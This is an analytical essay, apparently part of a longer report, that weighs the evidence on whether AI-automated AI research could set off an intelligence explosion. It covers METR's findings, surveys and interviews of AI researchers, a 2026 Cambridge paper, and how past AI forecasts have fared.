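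In another kind of test in 2026, called a shadow evaluation, researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could not have found the answers in their training data, because the papers were not yet public. The authors also know the problem's difficulties better than an outside grader would, though they may prefer results that resemble their own. A shadow evaluation can test much more of a research project than a coding benchmark. But the authors have already chosen a question good enough for a paper, so even excellent grades would not show that an agent could have chosen it.

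This fits what METR found inside Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So far in AI research, people have mostly decided what to try and used AI to try it faster.

### A one-off speed-up or a loop that sustains itself

A doubling of the pace would be important, but it wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. AI might have made researchers more productive once, like any other good tool, without the gains feeding back strongly enough to keep progress accelerating. The table shows three ways progress could continue after its pace doubles. The numbers are made up, and 1 is the pace before AI helped.

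| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain, after which ideas get harder to find | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gain that AI's growing help just maintains | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop that sustains itself | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |

The three cases look the same in the first year, and METR had only a year of data. Cotra points out that even a steady pace of 2 would require AI's contribution to keep growing, because faster research reaches the harder ideas sooner.

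The model of Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough way to interpret the doubling. In that model, a loop with only half the strength it needs to sustain itself doubles the pace of progress. On METR's figures, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4, where 1 is self-sustaining. The real strength could be higher, because the past year's improvements may not have had their full effect on research yet, and it could rise as AI takes over more of the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

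More years of data would help, but even a pace that keeps rising can be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the companies' combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if neither company grows faster than before. Similarly, the best score on a benchmark index could start to rise faster because a developer that had always improved quickly had taken the lead.

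To identify a self-sustaining loop, researchers would need to know how much compute and how many people went into each round of improvement. They could then test whether progress speeds up by more than expected from those inputs, and whether it speeds up again each time staff get a better model. METR used the dates when most employees got access to each model, which are better for this purpose than public release dates. Efficiency would be a better measure than benchmark scores because, according to METR, Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its models.

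A company could also run an experiment in which it randomly assigns its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to the rest. It would give every team the same number of chips and compare how much each team improves efficiency. If the teams with the newest model progress faster, and the advantage from each new model more than offsets the growing difficulty of the research, the returns exponent is above 1 over that range. The teams would need to work for at least one full generation time, the length of one round of improvement, and those without the newest model might object as strongly as METR's programmers did.

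## Expert opinion and the record of past forecasts

Researchers at AI companies see results they can't publish, so their opinions may reflect evidence that outsiders lack. But an opinion is evidence only if people would be less likely to hold it if it were false. Many of these researchers work together, read the same papers and own shares in the companies they talk about, so they might share an opinion even if it were false. Their past forecasts help show how much weight to give their opinions.

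### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance by about 2040 to 2050. The median estimate for machines greatly surpassing people after that was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within 30. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90 percent for the 30-year question, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 50 percent. Few people attend such conferences if they think the technology is impossible, so a survey's result depends heavily on which experts it samples.

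The research group AI Impacts has run larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it asked some respondents to judge the argument that AI doing nearly all research "could cause" technological progress to speed up more than tenfold within five years. Just over half put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at about even or higher.

The word "could" makes this result hard to interpret, because someone who gives a tenfold speed-up a 5 percent chance might still agree that it could happen. The question also assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so the answers concern only what would follow, which is p(B|A) in Nielsen's breakdown.

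According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, only 15 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2023 responded. Support among all those contacted would be about 8 percent if every nonrespondent had rejected the argument, and about 93 percent if every nonrespondent had accepted it. Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts took steps to reduce nonresponse bias, but the survey can't establish that most AI researchers hold this view.

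Small changes in wording also produce very different answers, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. It also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the phrasing.

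The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel's report in March 2025 that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, despite seeming to contradict it, because a researcher can believe both that today's methods are missing something important and that AI systems will help find it.

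### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can bring out people's reasons, which surveys mostly can't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

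Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

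The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while more of the academics expected major obstacles. Participants explained this difference in several ways. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have to impress investors.

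Company researchers' confidence is evidence for everyone else if it comes from results they have seen, but not if it comes from doubters never applying for the job. Former employees are a useful comparison because they have seen the inside of a company and no longer depend on it for a salary. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them, and some may still own shares.

The sample can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal connections and recommendations, though they did ask for people who disagreed. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also mentioned "exponential growth", which requires a returns exponent of only 1, so some participants may have had a milder process in mind than others.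 The researchers used Claude, whose developer is one of the companies in the study, to classify participants' positions for the charts.

### The Cambridge paper

In September 2026, 22 researchers argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that such an explosion could happen soon enough that governments should prepare now. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They published the paper through a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy.

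They concentrate on explosions driven by software, which don't have to wait for new chips. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single company's computers could do the work of millions of such researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. If efficiency kept improving only at its present pace, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

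The paper goes through the things that could stop the loop and is candid about how little anyone knows about some of them.

| Possible obstacle | Assessment by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Probably not enough to prevent an explosion, though the data are limited |
| Compute for experiments | Mixed evidence |
| Training data | Depends on the subject, and less of a problem where AI can check its own results |
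| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but the evidence is indirect |
| Slow steps such as training runs | No direct evidence |

On diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the ratio λ/β in three fields of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. But most of the ranges in Tadepalli's list of such estimates extend below 1. Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion fits the existing evidence, and that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the necessary threshold but is probably approaching it. Their conclusion is about what could happen, and the evidence supports it about as strongly as they state it.

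The 22 signatories rely on the same few studies, some of which they wrote, so their signatures are not 22 independent pieces of evidence. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that gives the figure for how much of the company's code AI writes, and two others helped write the study behind the assessment of hard-to-automate tasks. Anyone who has already weighed those studies would count them twice by raising their estimate again because of the paper. The signatures of Pachocki and Clark do add some evidence, because both have seen unpublished results and could have declined to sign.

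Financial interests could have influenced some of the signatories. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, and that Dawn Song, whom the paper lists under the University of California, Berkeley, is also a vice president at Meta. But the signatories ask governments to consider placing auditors inside AI companies and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Few companies would welcome these measures, although strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals.

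### Early predictions of human-level AI

Distinguished researchers have made wrong forecasts about AI before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, I. J. Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

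In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. If people predict about the same delay whether they are writing in 1965 or 2005, the dates probably reflect what sounds exciting but safe more than evidence about machines.

Early researchers were less optimistic than the famous predictions suggest. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 researchers in 1972, their median estimate was that human-level machine intelligence was about 50 years away, or around 2022. That was too early, but much closer than Simon's date.

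These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates, though the computer chess champion Simon predicted did eventually arrive. Simon was also extrapolating from a few programs that solved small puzzles, whereas forecasters today have several years of measurements. Measured trends can break too, but forecasters who use them can at least find out quickly when that happens.

### Forecasts since 2022

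In recent years, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In a 2022 tournament, according to Williams, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone is weak evidence of a pattern.

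There have been many more such misses, however. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some of the forecasts came from a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

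| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd | 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

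Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his forecasts for both benchmarks were still much too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The worst miss was in mathematics. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years.

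Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a less dramatic picture. Its survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for three other benchmarks were right or fairly close, and only the forecast for a cybersecurity test was far too low. How badly forecasters seem to have done therefore depends on which forecasters are counted. Todd's examples also overlap. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who bet on the new trend would have done well on mathematics, coding and time horizons together, so success on all three is closer to one correct forecast than to three.

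Forecasters who expected little change in the wider economy have done better. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

AI company leaders have a financial reason to predict rapid progress. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a start-up pursuing self-improving AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five predictions whose dates have passed. Elon Musk, for example, predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions.

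One of its misses is Dario Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. At his own company, Claude's share of the code passed 90 percent in September 2026, a year late. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Lermen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Tripling that period, to match the slow end of Todd's rule, gives early 2034. This is only a rough correction because the rule comes from much shorter forecasts, but it uses the leaders' predictions while adjusting for their record.

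### Williams on direction, speed and scale

In his November 2026 essay, the philosopher Williams concludes from this sort of record that believers in superintelligence are right about the direction of AI, but that the speed and scale of the change are open questions. He says they believe that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years and greatly speed up progress, that this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and that those machines will transform the world soon afterwards.

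Williams is sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on a mysterious mechanism that machines can't copy. Such a sceptic may still expect slower self-improvement, weaker and more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual social change than believers do.

His first reason for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, and believers expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Suppose agriculture and industry are the only comparable transformations in the past 12,000 years. The chance of one starting in any particular five-year period would then be about one in 1,200, and evidence for it would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,200 to make it as likely as not. That is a lot, but three independent pieces of evidence with ratios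 of 11 each would be enough. This rough calculation also treats the present as a typical five years, which it isn't, because companies are spending enormous sums on automating research. Even a low chance of the transformation starting soon wouldn't show that it is physically impossible.

Williams accepts that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them don't count against the direction believers predict. But believers would be right about the direction even in the fizzling case of Jones's equation. Whether there is an explosion depends on the speed and scale, which Williams leaves open.

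### From short-term forecasts to an explosion

Someone who has predicted AI progress well for several years deserves more trust about next year than someone who hasn't. But nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because there has never been one. A correct short-term forecast is evidence for an explosion only if the outcome was more likely under a theory that predicts an explosion than under one that doesn't.

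The olympiad allows a small test of this. In early 2022, Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden explosion, gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of gold by 2025. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual change, gave it 8 percent. The gold medal was therefore about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast, which is a modest point in his favor. The result is even weaker evidence about explosions, because human researchers built the winning systems, and both men's theories allowed for that.

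*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes the more direct prediction that AI will fully automate coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. That is impressive for such an aggressive forecast. At 65 percent, the advance to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the predictions they could grade mostly concerned what human researchers would achieve with AI's help. The advance to superintelligence depends on what happens after AI takes over the research, and the 2025 grades can't measure that.

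A forecaster's change of mind is more informative than a repeated opinion. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He had long expected gradual and manageable progress, so something he saw must have outweighed his earlier reasons. However, his warning is about losing control of AI, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

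It is even better when forecasters state in advance what would change their minds. A researcher at a large technology company told Field and colleagues that an explosion might seem closer if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. The TASTE test measures something similar, and in November 2026 the newest models did no better on it than guessing. A professor in the same study chose as a milestone a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Fourteen months later, proof checkers accepted 17 million lines that Alpöge had produced with Claude.
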